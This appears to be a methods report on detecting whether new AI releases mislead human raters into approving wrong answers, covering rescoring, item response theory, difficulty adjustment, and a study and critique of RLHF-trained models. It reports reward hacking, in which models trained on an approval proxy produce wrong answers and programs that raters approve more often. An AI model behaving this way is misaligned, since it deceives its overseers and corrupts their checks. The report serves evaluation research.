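School testing programmes routinely check for changes in raters. NAEP, a national programme of school tests in the United States, does this through trend scoring, in which current scorers mark answers from an earlier assessment and the programme compares their scores with the original ones. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers one such exercise, in which scorers in 2020 marked reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012.

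The results can be reassuring. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* reports an average agreement of 97% for fourth-grade mathematics in an international test of school mathematics and science. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a 2019 study in which essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The estimated cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point on the reporting scale. But school scorers work from detailed marking guides, and someone judging whether an unfamiliar proof is sound may have no comparable guide.

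*f* can also change substantially even when agreement is high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 old answers are wrong, and today's raters agree with 97% of the original verdicts. If the 30 changed verdicts are all wrong answers that raters now approve, *f* has risen by 30 points. Developers should therefore recalculate *f* and *m* from the new verdicts rather than rely on the agreement rate. The same agreement rate can also be good for one task and poor for another. NCES, the US agency that publishes NAEP's technical documentation, expects agreement to approach 100% on a simple two-point mathematics item but accepts 60% on a complex six-point writing item.

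The choice of which old answers to rescore also affects the comparison. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that agreement rates and a common statistical test for drift can both be misleading in rescoring studies, and that reweighting the sample only partly solves the problem. For example, if a developer rechecks only the wrong answers that earlier raters approved, today's raters will reject some by chance and look stricter than they are.

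### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The old release gets 400 wrong, the new one gets 100 wrong, and 80 items are in both groups. The comparison of *f* on both-wrong items then uses 80 pairs of answers.

A pair is discordant if raters approve one release's answer and reject the other's. If 40% of the pairs are discordant and *f* rises by 15 points, raters approve only the new release's answer in 22 pairs and only the old release's in 10. With *q* as the share of discordant pairs, *d* as the rise in *f* and *n* as the number of pairs, the standard error is

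√[(*q* − *d*²)/*n*] = √[(0.40 − 0.15²)/80] = 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point rise therefore runs from about 1.5 to 28.5 points.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs and treats each as a coin toss. A fair coin would give a split of 22 to 10, or a more uneven one in either direction, about 5.0% of the time, which is almost exactly the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the real rise is 15 points, chance would make the split less uneven than this in about half of studies this size, and the test would miss the rise. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need roughly 140 both-wrong items, which means about 1,750 items of the same kind in total.

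With very few discordant pairs, even a one-sided result is inconclusive. When Yang and Hou compared the two length limits for DeepSeek, all five answers that changed went from unfinished to finished. The same test gives this result a probability of 6.25%.

Having more raters judge each answer reduces the standard error by averaging out their disagreements. In the example, the variance per pair is 0.3775, the numerator of the formula above. Suppose 0.25 of this comes from raters disagreeing about the same answer and 0.1275 comes from real differences between items. Three raters per answer would reduce the 0.25 to about 0.083, and the standard error would fall from 6.9 to 5.1 points. Even an unlimited number of raters could not bring it below 4.0 points, because the differences between items would remain.

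Adding hard items helps because it produces more pairs in which both answers are wrong. The table compares adding 400 items of the original kind, 8% of which both releases miss, with adding 400 harder items, 30% of which both miss.

| Test | Both-wrong items | Standard error, one rater per answer | Standard error, three raters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 items | 80 | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |
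| With 400 more of the same kind | 112 | 5.8 points | 4.3 points |
| With 400 harder items | 200 | 4.3 points | 3.2 points |

Adding raters costs less than adding items when verified answers are expensive. Going from one rater to three on the 80 both-wrong items takes 320 more verdicts, while 400 new items need 800 verdicts and 400 verified answers. The developer should mix right answers in with the wrong ones, because raters who see only wrong answers may learn to expect mistakes.

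### Anchor items and linked scales

A developer cannot use the same test forever. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the same problem in educational testing. When a test is repeated, people remember the questions or reach the top of the scale, but if the questions change, the same score may represent a different level of ability. Testers therefore keep some questions, called anchor items, in successive versions of a test and use them to put the results on one scale. The paper suggests that BIG-Bench, a benchmark that appears in both versions of a leaderboard and is partly comparable between them, could serve this purpose for language models.

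The method usually relies on item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers an item correctly is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)]).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and *a* is the item's discrimination, how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. If *b* is 0, a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 88% of the time when *a* is 2. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same *a*.

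The prediction depends on ability and difficulty only through their difference, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every *θ* and *b* and halving every *a* leaves the predictions unchanged. Testers often set the mean ability of the group that took a form to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An unchanged item then appears easier when a stronger group takes it.

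Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on an old form, and −1, −0.5 and 0 on a new one. They are half as far apart on the new scale, so one new unit equals two old ones. Doubling the new values gives −2, −1 and 0, and adding 1 recovers the old difficulties. The conversion is therefore

old scale = 2 × new scale + 1.

An ability of 0.5 on the new form converts to 2 on the old scale, and the same conversion applies to the difficulty of every new item.

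Researchers can also link sets of items by running the same models on them. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every item, so the researchers can align separate groups of items by how the models perform on them. People can rarely answer every item in a large collection, but a developer can run an old release on a new test form as long as it still has the model.

These methods link forms by how hard their items are to solve. To compare *f* between forms, the developer must also link the raters, which can be done by having raters in each round judge the same set of old answers. In the formula, *θ* then stands for a rater's skill at checking and *b* for how hard an answer is to judge. The set needs both right and wrong answers, because a rater who approved everything would get a perfect score on a set of only right ones.

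#### Checking whether an anchor has shifted

An anchor is useful only if its difficulty, relative to the other items, is the same for both groups. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder or easier for one group than for another of the same ability. For example, an item that has leaked into a new release's training data would be unusually easy for that release.

A shifted anchor can make the other items appear to have changed. For example, if one of five items becomes two units easier and the developer uses it alone to link the forms, it will appear stable and the other four, which have not changed, will appear two units harder. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) works through a similar case and explains that comparing two items can show that their relative difficulty has changed, but not which item changed. The developer can resolve this by assuming that most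 items are unchanged, but that assumption fails if most of the test has leaked.

Sensible methods can still lead to different anchors. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) analyzes a 13-item exam that two groups of students took in back-to-back sessions. The researchers considered item 10 a natural anchor because they expected it to work the same way for both groups. They also tried selecting the anchor that concentrates the differences between groups in as few items as possible, which led to item 12.

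Using many anchor items reduces dependence on any one. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) explains that when testers fit the conversion to the whole set, individual anchors can shift as long as the set is stable overall. Its method gives more weight to anchors with more responses, removes those with unreliable estimates, and carries the uncertainty in the conversion into later results.

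Testers can also remove shifted anchors in rounds. They start with all items, measure which ones behave differently between groups, drop the worst, and measure every item again against those that remain. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses three such rounds to find items that behave similarly across model families, though it uses them to score models, not to link successive tests.

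### Saturated items, leaked items and retired models

Fixed items become less useful as models improve. If a later release missed only 20 of the 1,000 items, and the old release had also missed 15 of those 20, the standard error in the earlier example would be about 16 points. The developer would have to add harder items and run every earlier release on them too.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a way to extend a test automatically. When a model is too strong for the existing anchors, a search procedure combines requests with features that make them harder until it finds items that the model passes about half the time. A reference panel of other models then answers the new items, which places them on the existing scale. Items with a 50% pass rate are good for measuring ability, but items that releases fail more often are better for measuring *f*, because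 only wrong answers count toward it.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that leakage, the presence of test items in a model's training data, may inflate scores. A release that has memorized the answers to 50 of the 1,000 items could gain up to five percentage points of correctness without being more capable. Those items would also drop out of the both-wrong set. If raters usually overrate answers to such items, leakage would narrow the gap and could hide persuasion.

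The developer can keep the items private and compare the new release's results on old items with its results on new ones of similar difficulty. It should also keep the raters' verdicts out of training. Otherwise, the next release could learn what these raters approve on these items, and its *f* would be weak evidence about other tasks.

Retired models cannot answer new items, which is another obstacle. Before retiring a model, a developer should save the full text of several answers to every item, along with the instructions and settings. Current raters can then judge the saved answers alongside new ones. They need the full text, not just the final answer, to judge how convincing a response is. Yang and Hou had not kept the full text of some Qwen responses, so their later checks of those responses had to rely on the extracted answers.

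If the developer adds harder items after retiring a release, linking can estimate how many of them the release would have answered correctly, but not how often raters would have approved its wrong answers.

### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key sometimes survive expert review and can make correct approvals look false. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very difficult problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

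Wrong answer keys are probably more common on hard items, since fewer people can check them, but the FrontierMath update does not clearly show this. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest tier (38%). However, it removed 14% of Tier 4 problems outright, compared with 2% in Tiers 1–3. Even the lower tiers are hard by ordinary standards, so these figures cannot show how error rates differ between easy and hard items.

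Mistakes in the answer key are easier to notice on easy items, because nearly every release contradicts the key with the same answer. On hard items, they can make a new release seem better at persuading raters to approve wrong answers. Suppose 10 of the 80 both-wrong items have wrong keys, and the more capable new release answers all 10 correctly while the old release gets them wrong. If raters approve 40% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, whichever release wrote them, the old release's measured *f* is 40%. The new release's is (70 × 40% + 10 × 90%)/80, or about 46%, and the apparent six-point rise comes entirely from the mistakes in the key.

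Item response theory can help find such items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Land and Bikel, who use it to identify likely labelling errors and ambiguous items. One warning sign is a negative *a*, which means stronger models match the answer key less often than weaker ones.

Scoring can be wrong even when the answer key is right. Yang and Hou first used an automatic scorer, which put the DeepSeek models 7.89 points below the Qwen models on the mathematics questions. They then had three AI models recheck 164 answers that the scorer had not accepted, from runs at both length limits. The judges did not know which model had written each answer, and all three correctly judged 100 control answers mixed in with the rest. When Yang and Hou counted an answer as correct if all three judges accepted it, DeepSeek was 6.89 points ahead.

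However, the researchers rechecked 70 of the 75 DeepSeek answers that the scorer had not accepted at the 2,048-token limit, but only 24 of Qwen's 77. DeepSeek could therefore have gained up to 23 points and Qwen only about 5. Yang and Hou attribute the reversal to the combination of which answers were rechecked and how they were judged, and note that agreement among AI judges does not prove an answer correct. A developer who audits an answer key or a scorer should apply the same selection rule to every release. The audit should also include a sample of the answers originally marked correct, to find mistakes in both directions.

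## Adjusting for difficulty when the tasks differ

A developer often cannot give two releases the same test. The old release may have been retired, or the only ratings may come from ordinary traffic, where each release answered different requests. The developer can instead score the difficulty of every task and compare the releases on tasks with similar scores. The developer also needs to check at least a random sample of the rated answers against verified ones to learn which approvals were false.

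### Ways to score difficulty

Experts can rate task difficulty directly, and a written scale with examples helps them agree. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had five people rate tasks on such scales. The raters' agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Experts are too slow and expensive to rate large amounts of traffic, but a single panel can rate a sample of tasks from both releases in random order.

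Measuring difficulty by the time a person would need puts very different kinds of work on one scale. Few people record that time, so developers rely on estimates. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation was 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw only each task's title and description, and 0.50 for the software developers, who knew the code. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, which makes easy and hard tasks look more alike than they are.

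METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that a model's time estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of people's, and usually longer. That comparison used only 34 tasks, and the human figures were themselves estimates. Time also depends on a task's length as well as its difficulty, since ten simple additions take longer than one but need no more mathematical skill.

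The 2024 survey by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues avoids this problem by using a 0-to-100 scale of expected human failure. But the scale relies on measures specific to each type of task, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and there is no obvious equivalent measure for a request to review a contract or plan an experiment.

A developer can also ask a model to rate difficulty, which is cheap but unreliable without a detailed scale. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) examined 378 questions that a language model had written and labelled easy, medium or hard. The labels mostly reflected the length of the text and the type of thinking the model had assigned to each question.

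If a model underestimates the difficulty of every task by the same amount, the developer can still match tasks of equal difficulty, so this error does less damage than putting tasks in the wrong order. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-item national exam in Brazil. It also reports that models taking tests in place of people can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which used questions from Brazil's ENEM exam, recommends models as a low-cost first screen after calibration, with people still checking the results.

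### The ADeLe scales

ADeLe, a system by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, gives a model much more guidance. Its 18 scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and volume (how long the task takes). Each runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a description and three example tasks for every level. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that the five people had also rated, GPT-4o's ratings had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with the levels the group agreed on after discussion.

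Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the scales predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks. This is good evidence that the scales capture what makes a task hard for a model to solve.

The levels fit human difficulty less evenly. On the original scales, each step up is meant to cut the share of people who can do a task by a factor of ten. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) estimated the factor at about 32 for volume, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but only about 1 for comprehension. A developer should therefore keep the scales separate and treat each level as its own category, because an average of all 18 scales would count a step in comprehension as much as a step in volume.

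Even these factors are uncertain, because the researchers used language models to extrapolate from test-takers to the world population. They checked the method by having models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. On the TIMSS school tests, the predictions correlated with the true success rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroup's unadjusted rates correlated with them at about 0.83.

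### Circular scores

Models' failure rates are another common measure of difficulty, but they are circular if they come from the releases being compared. If a developer calls a task hard whenever the release that received it got it wrong, every wrong answer is on a "hard" task. In the original task-mix example, the false approval rate (*f*) on "hard" tasks would then rise from 38.7% to 57.9%, the same as before any adjustment.

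Averaging over many models reduces the problem, but the difficulty score still depends on which models are included. If six of ten models fail a task, its failure rate is 60%. Add ten newer models, of which two fail, and the rate drops to 40%, though the task hasn't changed. A developer who scored last year's tasks with the old group and this year's with the larger one would give equally hard tasks lower scores this year. The new release would then seem to mislead raters on easier tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues raise this instability as an objection to item response theory and other methods that estimate difficulty from a population of models, and it is one reason they define their levels in words.

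A developer who uses failure rates should choose a fixed group of models that excludes the two releases and their close relatives, and run that group on every task from both periods.

### When a solving score misses checking difficulty

Most of these scores measure how hard a problem is to solve, but *f* depends on how hard its answers are to check. For the AI checkers that Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested, problems' failure rates did not predict how often the checkers caught wrong answers, so adjusting for failure rates would have done little to make false approval rates comparable.

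AI judges cannot simply supply the missing score either. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of 1,600 summaries. Humans and AI judges agreed moderately on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37), but much less on which were hard to judge after controlling for quality (0.18). Leaving out the smallest AI judges did not fix the weak agreement on difficulty.

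A better approach is to measure checking difficulty with the developer's own raters. The developer samples tasks from each period, collects wrong answers from a few unrelated models, and has current raters judge them. If raters approve a larger share of the wrong answers on tasks with high difficulty scores, the score is useful for adjusting *f*. If they don't, the developer needs a different score, even if the first one accurately predicts whether models will solve a task.

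### Stratifying and reweighting

The simplest adjustment, stratification, divides tasks into difficulty levels and compares the releases within each one. Reweighting then combines the results across levels into a single figure, using the same reference mix of difficulty levels for both releases.

In the original example, 80% of the old release's tasks were easy and 20% hard, while the new release's were 40% easy and 60% hard. A natural reference mix is the average of the two, 60% easy and 40% hard. Each answer is weighted by its difficulty level's share of the reference mix divided by that level's share of the release's own tasks. For the old release, the weights are 60/80 = 0.75 for easy tasks and 40/20 = 2 for hard ones. For the new release, they are 1.5 for easy tasks and 0.67 for hard ones. With these weights, the approval–correctness gap is 15 points for the old release and 9.75 for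 the new one, which is 5.25 points narrower. This difference matches the within-level effect in the Kitagawa decomposition, which uses the same average mix.

To compare *f* instead of the gap, the developer has to match the difficulty mix of the two releases' wrong answers. Reweighting the tasks isn't enough, because a release that gets more easy tasks right will still have a larger share of its errors on hard ones.

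Large weights make the result less precise. If the old release had answered 1,000 tasks, the weights above would make its result about as precise as one from 800 equally weighted answers. If only 2% of those tasks had been hard, each answer to a hard task would have a weight of 20, and the result would be only about as precise as one from 120 equally weighted answers.

### A logistic model of approval

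With several difficulty scores and many raters, the strata soon become too small. A logistic regression uses all the wrong answers at once. It predicts the log-odds of approval, the logarithm of the chance that a rater approves a wrong answer divided by the chance that the rater rejects it:

log-odds of approval = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × release + *β*₂ × difficulty + *β*₃ × release × difficulty + item effect + rater effect.

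Release is coded 0 for old and 1 for new, and difficulty is coded 0 for easy and 1 for hard. The table gives the coefficients for the original example, in which neither release is more persuasive, and for a variant in which raters approve 70% of the new release's wrong answers on hard tasks instead of 60%. Both examples leave out differences among items and among raters.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Original | Variant |
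|---|---|---|---|
| *β*₀ | Log-odds of approval for the old release on easy tasks | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| *β*₁ | Change from old to new release on easy tasks | 0 | 0 |
| *β*₂ | Difference between hard and easy tasks for the old release | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| *β*₃ | Extra change from old to new release on hard tasks | 0 | 0.44 |

A developer could easily misread *β*₁ as the overall effect of the new release. In the variant, *β*₁ is zero, even though raters approve more of the new release's wrong answers on hard tasks. The change on hard tasks is *β*₁ + *β*₃, or 0.44, which multiplies the odds of approval by about 1.56. Converting the results back into percentages at each level of difficulty is safer. The same rise in percentage points can be a different rise in log-odds, so the fitted model can show an interaction even if *f* has risen by ten points everywhere.

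The rater effect allows some raters to be more lenient than others. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed 13,036 ratings of how offensive online comments were, from 262 people. An earlier analysis of the same dataset, which allowed only for differences between items, had found that raters' characteristics affected their ratings. When Maurer and colleagues also included an effect for each rater, no characteristic had a clear effect on its own, and they suggest that the added rater effect may be the reason. Similarly, if the model omits the rater effect, a few lenient raters who judged mostly the new release could create an apparent release effect.

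When there are only a few raters, an ordinary coefficient for each one is enough. *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025) used this approach and found that complex questions significantly lowered annotators' accuracy, and that one annotator was significantly more accurate than the baseline.

The item effect accounts for the dependence between verdicts on the same answer. It does not adjust for difficulty when each release answered different items, because item effects are assumed to be unrelated to the release. If the new release's tasks are harder in ways the difficulty score doesn't measure, *β*₁ and *β*₃ will include the effect of that extra difficulty.

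Fitting the model also requires individual verdicts rather than majority votes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used a similar regression, with effects for dataset, item and participant, to compare people working alone with three ways of combining people and AI. All three combinations were significantly more accurate in the analysis of individual answers, with odds of a correct answer 2.7 to 2.8 times as high, but none of the differences was significant in the analysis of majority votes.

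The definition of a wrong answer matters too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) fits a mixed-effects model to labelling errors and, in one version, counts any departure from the annotators' consensus as an error. That definition would not work for studying persuasion, because an answer that fooled most raters would count as right.

### Tasks that only the new release received

None of these methods can show how raters would have judged the old release on tasks it never received. Stratifying leaves an empty cell, and reweighting requires division by zero. Regression is more dangerous because it still produces an answer by extending the trend from easier tasks.

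Suppose difficulty has four levels and the old release received tasks only at the first two, where its *f* was 20% and 30%. Extending that trend linearly in log-odds predicts an *f* of 56% at level four. If raters would approve 70% of wrong answers at that level from either release, the regression will attribute the 14-point difference to the new release.

If the old release can no longer be run on the new tasks, the comparison should cover only the levels both releases received, or give bounds. Suppose 30% of the wrong answers in the reference mix are at levels the old release never received, and the old release's *f* on the other 70% is 35%. Its overall *f* could be from 24.5%, if raters would have rejected every wrong answer on the missing tasks, to 54.5%, if they would have approved every one. If the new release's *f* is 50%, the change is between a fall of 4.5 points and a rise of 25.5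 points.

An extra assumption can narrow the range. If raters approved 45% of the old release's wrong answers on the hardest tasks it received, we might assume they would have approved at least that share on harder ones. The old release's overall *f* would then be at least 38%, and the rise at most 12 points. The range still includes zero, so these ratings alone cannot show that raters have become easier to mislead.

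### What mislabelled tasks do

Poor difficulty labels can leave most of the confounding in place even though the developer appears to have removed it. In the original example, raters approve 20% of wrong answers on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, whichever release wrote them. Suppose the developer mislabels a fifth of the easy tasks as hard and a fifth of the hard tasks as easy.

| Per 100 tasks | "Easy", old | "Easy", new | "Hard", old | "Hard", new |
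|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 15.6 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 29.2 |
| Of these, on tasks that are really hard | 2.8 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 28.8 |
| Wrong answers approved | 4.2 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 17.4 |
| False approval rate (*f*) | 27% | 53% | 51% | 59% |

The false approval rate appears to rise at both levels, although it has not changed at either. The effect is largest on "easy" tasks because the new release makes few mistakes on tasks that really are easy. Mislabelled hard tasks account for 82% of the new release's wrong answers in that group, compared with 18% for the old release.

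With an equal mix of "easy" and "hard" wrong answers, the adjusted rise is about 17 points, barely less than the unadjusted rise of 19. The logistic model does no better. In it, the odds of approval on "easy" tasks triple and *β*₃ is negative, which suggests that persuasion works best on easy tasks. Even with better labels that misclassified only a tenth of tasks, *f* on "easy" tasks would still appear to rise from 24% to 47%.

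A developer who knows the mislabelling rate can calculate the true counts, because each labelled group is a known mixture of easy and hard tasks. Assuming a rate of exactly 20% recovers the correct rates. But the new release has so few errors on easy tasks that a small mistake in the assumed rate makes the estimates unusable. Assuming 22%, for example, gives a negative number of approved wrong answers on easy tasks. The developer should have experts relabel a random sample from each release, then repeat the analysis over the range of mislabelling rates consistent with that sample.

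### Task controls in the Economic Index

The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index includes an example of adjusting for the task. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

These users might have brought tasks that Claude was better at. Anthropic therefore added a separate term for each occupational task and each cluster of similar requests, so that the regression compared users only within the same narrow kind of work. The advantage fell to about 3 points, then rose to about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. Differences in tasks therefore seem to account for some of the original advantage, but adding controls does not always make an effect smaller.

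The remaining points don't show that experience makes people better at using Claude. Requests within the cluster covering corporate financial analysis, valuation and modelling, for example, could vary greatly in difficulty. Anthropic also acknowledges that the advantage could reflect who signed up early and who stayed.

Claude also judged whether each conversation succeeded, without verified answers. If experienced users write clearer requests or react differently to mistakes, Claude might rate their conversations as more successful even when the answers are no better. Controlling for the task would not remove that error. A developer who used a model to decide which answers were correct would have the same problem, and a persuasive release might mislead that model as well as the raters.

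### Adjusting too much

An adjustment can also remove part of the effect the developer is looking for. Suppose training has made a release more persuasive on hard tasks only, raising *f* there from 60% to 80%. In the original example, hard tasks accounted for 47% of the old release's wrong answers and 95% of the new one's. The overall rise in *f* is therefore about 9 points when weighted to the old mix of errors and about 19 when weighted to the new mix. Both figures are correct, but a developer who reported only the first would understate how much the change affects current users. Developers can avoid this by reporting the rise at each difficulty level.

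A convincing release may also attract harder requests, because people who trust it ask more of it. Suppose a new release is right as often as the old one at each level of difficulty, but raters approve its wrong answers five percentage points more often. Because it is more persuasive, users also raise the share of hard tasks from 20% to 40%. Answers that are both wrong and approved rise from 11.6 to 21.2 per 100 tasks. If the developer adjusts for difficulty by holding the task mix at its old level, the figure rises only to 13.1, so the adjustment removes 8.1 of the 9.6 extra false approvals that persuasion caused.

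A developer should report the figures with and without the difficulty adjustment and investigate why the task mix changed. For example, the developer could check whether the same users began sending harder requests after the release.

Difficulty scores should be based on the task alone. If raters score difficulty after reading the model's answer, a persuasive answer might make a hard problem look easy. The score would then partly reflect how persuasive the answer was, and controlling for it could hide or exaggerate a change in the approval–correctness gap.

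### How much hidden difficulty would explain the rise

Even a good score will miss some of what makes answers hard to check. A sensitivity analysis calculates how large the missing part would have to be to explain the result. Suppose *f* is still eight points higher for the new release after adjustment. Some tasks might contain a trap that the score misses, such as a special case that most raters forget, and the approval rate for wrong answers might be 30 points higher on those tasks. To account for the whole rise, the share of wrong answers that come from tasks with traps would have to be about 27 points higher for the new release than for the old one, since 8/30 is about 0.27.

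To test this, the developer can randomly choose 100 wrong answers from each release and have experts check the tasks for such traps, without telling them which release gave each answer. A 27-point difference would be easy to see in these samples. If the experts found a five-point difference, the traps would explain only about 1.5 points of the rise.

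## Tests that tell learned persuasion from rising difficulty

The rival explanations of a widening gap predict different results when a developer changes the comparison. For each of five conditions, the table shows whether the new release should still have a higher false approval rate (*f*). In the first four rows, one pool of raters judges all the answers over the same period.

| Is *f* still higher... | Harder task mix | Subtler surviving errors | Changed rater habits | Learned persuasion |
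|---|---|---|---|---|
| when both releases answer the same items? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| on items that both get wrong? | No | Perhaps, but by less | No | Yes |
| on easy items alone? | No | Hardly | No | Yes, unless persuasion works only where checking is hard |
| after human-feedback training of the same base model? | No | Only if training also makes the model more capable | No | Yes |
| when raters don't know which release wrote an answer? | Yes | Yes | Not if trust in the new release caused the rise | Yes |

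Subtler errors are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because they can raise *f* in most of the places where persuasion would. The test in the fourth row helps most, because it compares one base model before and after human-feedback training, so little differs except the training.

### One base model before and after training

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They first trained two small open models to imitate examples: Llama-2-7B for reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming problems. They then used reinforcement learning to make each model score highly on a reward that stood in for human approval. Raters judged answers from before and after the reinforcement learning.

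For each reading question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and a general one that had learned from public votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem. In a pilot study, raters had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

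The main study used 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five raters judged the reading answers, at three minutes a question, and 10 students judged the programs, at ten minutes each. Neither group knew which model had written an answer or saw the same question twice, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had already dropped candidates who agreed blindly with the model's arguments or tested programs carelessly.

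| | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | *f* on both-wrong items, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

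A harder task mix can't explain the rise, because both models answered the same questions and *f* covers only questions that both got wrong. Rater carelessness is also unlikely, because reading raters used the full three minutes for both models, and programming raters spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the earlier model's, and wrote slightly more tests. Correctness barely changed, so the trained models had not simply corrected their easier mistakes. In general, their wrong answers were more coherent and better supported, and their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests raters tried.

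Each comparison included about 100 questions that both models got wrong. If the two verdicts on each question were independent, each rise in *f* would have a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the rises. The real uncertainty is larger, especially in the programming study, which had only ten raters, because each rater judged many answers. Nine of those ten made more mistakes on the trained model's programs (*p* = 0.049).

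### A control trained on verified answers

Any further training might make wrong answers more convincing, even without a reward for approval. Wen and colleagues therefore trained control models with verified correctness as the reward. They rewarded reading answers that chose the right option and programs that passed all the unit tests. Raters judged the controls on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and *f* rose much less than with the approval-based rewards.

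The reading control has a serious weakness. Its reward depended only on the chosen option, so training never improved the explanations that raters read. These were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure, which counted as disapproval. The low *f* may therefore reflect poor explanations. A better control would also be trained to explain its answers clearly, so that raters compared models with similar skill at writing arguments.

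The programming control is more informative, because the reward depended on the same program that raters judged. During training, the reward checked one version's programs with only the two simplest tests and the other's with all the tests. Raters became more confident and better calibrated with the version trained on all the tests. This supports the idea that a weak check teaches a model to produce errors that the check misses. But neither version was trained on human ratings of programs, so the result depends on how well the two-test reward imitates human approval.

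### What the critique changes

Chandna and colleagues examined the study's code and found that neither the model nor the reward models had enough information about the reading questions. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were given the question, both options and the argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no way to check it.

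A model trained this way can do little better than guess and defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of cases. The programming problems were less affected, but the original code still cut off about a third of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to follow.

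The critics then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model without the information that was missing from the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern they call reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. The missing information therefore made a large difference to accuracy, but it can't be the only reason for the original pattern. They see this as a sign that the original result is fragile.

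Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so these experiments did not measure *f*. It can rise even when accuracy rises. Suppose raters approved 45% of wrong answers before training and 70% after it, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Approved wrong answers would fall from 23% to just under 20% of all answers, but each wrong answer would be much more likely to mislead someone. Accuracy near chance does not show that persuasion is absent either, because a model can gain approval without getting fewer answers right.

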